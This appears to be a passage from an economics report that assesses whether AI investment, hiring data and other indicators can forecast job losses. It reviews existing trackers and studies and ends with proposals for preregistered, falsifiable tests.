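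The household result also depends heavily on how the data are weighted. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the gap shrank from 12 percent to 2 percent and was indistinguishable from zero.

### Rules that existing monitors follow

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains the Transformation Tracker, which follows 12 national indicators to see whether AI is causing explosive economic growth. The indicators cover output, productivity, interest rates, energy use, capital's share of income and the composition of the capital stock. The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019 and measures how far the series usually deviates from it. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019, assuming the trend has been flat since 2010. The lab rates the latest one-year average as mild evidence of transformation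 if it is at or above the 80th percentile of the simulated paths, strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th, and contradictory evidence if it is in the bottom fifth.

In May 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated seven indicators as showing no evidence, three as showing mild evidence and two as showing strong evidence. By 1 July, a fourth indicator showed mild evidence. If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would on average give about 2.4 of the 12 a mild or strong rating, including 0.6 a strong one. The actual totals are higher, but some indicators overlap, and software counts toward two of them.

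The strong ratings also depend heavily on the assumption of a flat trend. The two measures rated strong are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, and both have been rising for a long time. A share that has risen by a steady 0.3 percentage points a year since before 2010 would now be almost five points above its 2010 level. It could earn a strong rating even though its trend did not change when AI arrived. The lab assumes a flat trend on purpose, because it regards a persistent trend as evidence of transformation. For early warning of job losses, a change in the trend would be more informative.

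The indicator most closely related to investment, computers and other information equipment as a share of all business equipment, was rated mild in May. The share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since returned to its level of the early 2000s. That earlier high came around the time of a jobless recovery, but one precedent isn't enough to test the indicator, and many of the jobs lost then were at companies that made the equipment.

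The lab leaves the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor out of its tracker because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It also says it prefers direct measures of economic impact to leading indicators. The tracker was therefore not built to give a warning, though it could help confirm one.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models a crisis in which AI cuts workers' income and therefore their spending. It lists 11 predictions, each with a data source and a result that would refute it. One is that unemployment will rise or wages will stagnate in white-collar occupations exposed to AI. Faster wage growth or lower unemployment there than in comparison occupations through 2028 would refute it. Another is that new kinds of work won't keep pace with automation. Chen would give up this prediction if jobs that complement AI absorbed workers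 at the rates seen in earlier waves of automation.

Stating in advance what result would refute a prediction is an improvement on most warnings, but some of the tests are too easy to pass. Wages in occupations exposed to AI grew more slowly than elsewhere from 2019 to 2023, but Chen found the same pattern from 2015 to 2019, before generative AI. The additional slowdown after 2019 was small enough to be chance. The wage prediction could therefore come true just because an old trend continued. None of the 11 predictions uses corporate investment.

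Esposito and Zhang propose a single number, the net reinstatement ratio, to compare new work with work that automation removes:

$$R=\frac{\text{paid hours in additional activities}}{\text{paid hours displaced from established production}}$$

A ratio above one means new activities use more paid hours than automation has removed since a chosen base year. At the hypothetical support desk, which lost five jobs' worth of old work and gained one in new tasks, the ratio is 0.2. The extra job from higher sales doesn't count, because it is not a new activity.

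Nobody has measured the ratio of new work to lost work for AI. As a historical stand-in, Esposito and Zhang estimated that 20.1 percent of labor in 2018 went to job titles added since 1990, and divided that by the employment lost in shrinking occupations. If an occupation counts as shrinking whenever it grew more slowly than total employment, the ratio is 1.09, which is close to balance. If only outright losses count, it is 2.92, or almost three new hours for each one lost.

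A current ratio would be even harder to calculate. The denominator requires an estimate of how many hours people would have worked without automation, and official statistics are slow to record the new work in the numerator. Much of that work may never appear on a payroll. The number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. Esposito and Zhang use average receipts to convert the increase in these businesses to about 1.3 million payroll jobs, though most of the businesses are part-time and nothing links the rise to AI.

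### Scoring the signals

The table compares the main candidates by how well past data support them as warnings of job losses.

| Signal | Past test | Direction | Lead time | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capex | Failed around the 2001 recession | Usually rises and falls with jobs | None found | An ordinary boom |
| Composition of capex | High-tech share peaked before the 2001 losses; weak results in other countries | Unclear | Months to years, not stable | A technology boom such as the late 1990s |
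| Spending on automation services | Dutch firms, 2000-2016 | More departures of long-serving staff; slower growth at the firm | Losses start in the same year and build over five | A growing firm that loses few people |
| AI spending per worker | US firms, 2021-2026 | More jobs at small heavy spenders, no clear change at larger firms | None shown for job losses | A startup that is expanding |
| Data-center capex | None | Construction jobs rise first; later effect unknown | Unknown | Servers that train models or serve customers abroad |
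| Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs | Similar gaps after 2001 and 2008 | Falls in downturns as well as now | Months ahead of official figures on the same workers | A recession |

Spending on automation services has the best-tested link to individual workers' losses, but no country publishes the figures early enough to give a warning. Data on the hiring of young workers are the most current, but they have been a poor guide to why hiring changes. Data-center capex is published soonest of the investment figures, but it has no track record as a warning because companies have never before built computing for rent on this scale.

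### What a real test would need

The data for a better test exist in separate places. ADP has data on hiring by age and occupation but removes firms' names, Ramp can see AI payments but not what each worker does, and the Census Bureau has employer records that don't show occupations. Meng and Chen argue that researchers need each employer's decisions about recruiting, replacing leavers and ending jobs, linked to a measure of the employer's AI use before each decision. Researchers would also need sales or output data to rule out a drop in orders as the cause.

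The Dutch survey and tax records that Bessen and colleagues used show that much of the necessary matching is possible, but even those records don't include workers' occupations. In the United States, employers already report each worker's pay every quarter for unemployment insurance, and adding a job code to that report would supply the missing occupations. A government agency could match the records and release only totals for groups of firms, so that outsiders couldn't see any individual company's plans.

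Forecasters also need to commit to their predictions, including the timing, before they see the results. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) scored occupations by how far AI agents could displace them and compared the scores with changes in employment between May 2023 and May 2024. Across 296 pairs of occupation and region, it found almost no correlation (−0.04). The paper explains this by placing the start of rapid displacement at about the second quarter of 2024, so that most of the losses would come later. That may be true, and the occupational survey is poorly suited to measuring changes over one year. But a forecast can't be tested if its date can be moved whenever the losses fail to appear.

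Meng and Chen did part of this by time-stamping a plan that named two periods to compare and a test of unemployment, and by marking later additions as exploratory. In the planned tests, they found no clear gap up to June 2025, the 12 percent gap in the later period, and no difference in unemployment.

A forecaster could commit to a prediction based on investment that is just as specific. In January 2027, for example, they could publish a rule that flags any firm whose spending on automation services is at least three times its average over the previous three years. They could predict that by the end of 2029 the flagged firms will employ at least 5 percent fewer clerks than similar firms with the same sales growth, and state that a smaller gap will count as failure. They would also have to list every other rule they tried, keep the data as first published, and test the rule on firms whose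 data they didn't use to design it.

The hypothetical signal appears at 30 percent of firms that cut staff and 20 percent of those that don't. A forecaster would need only about 300 firms of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of telling this signal from a worthless one. The firms should come from several years, since one recession could otherwise hit them all. Results on hiring could arrive within a year or two, because Roesch found that Dutch firms hired about half as many people after automating. The income losses of long-serving workers took five years to build, so the full results for spending in 2027 would come in 2032.
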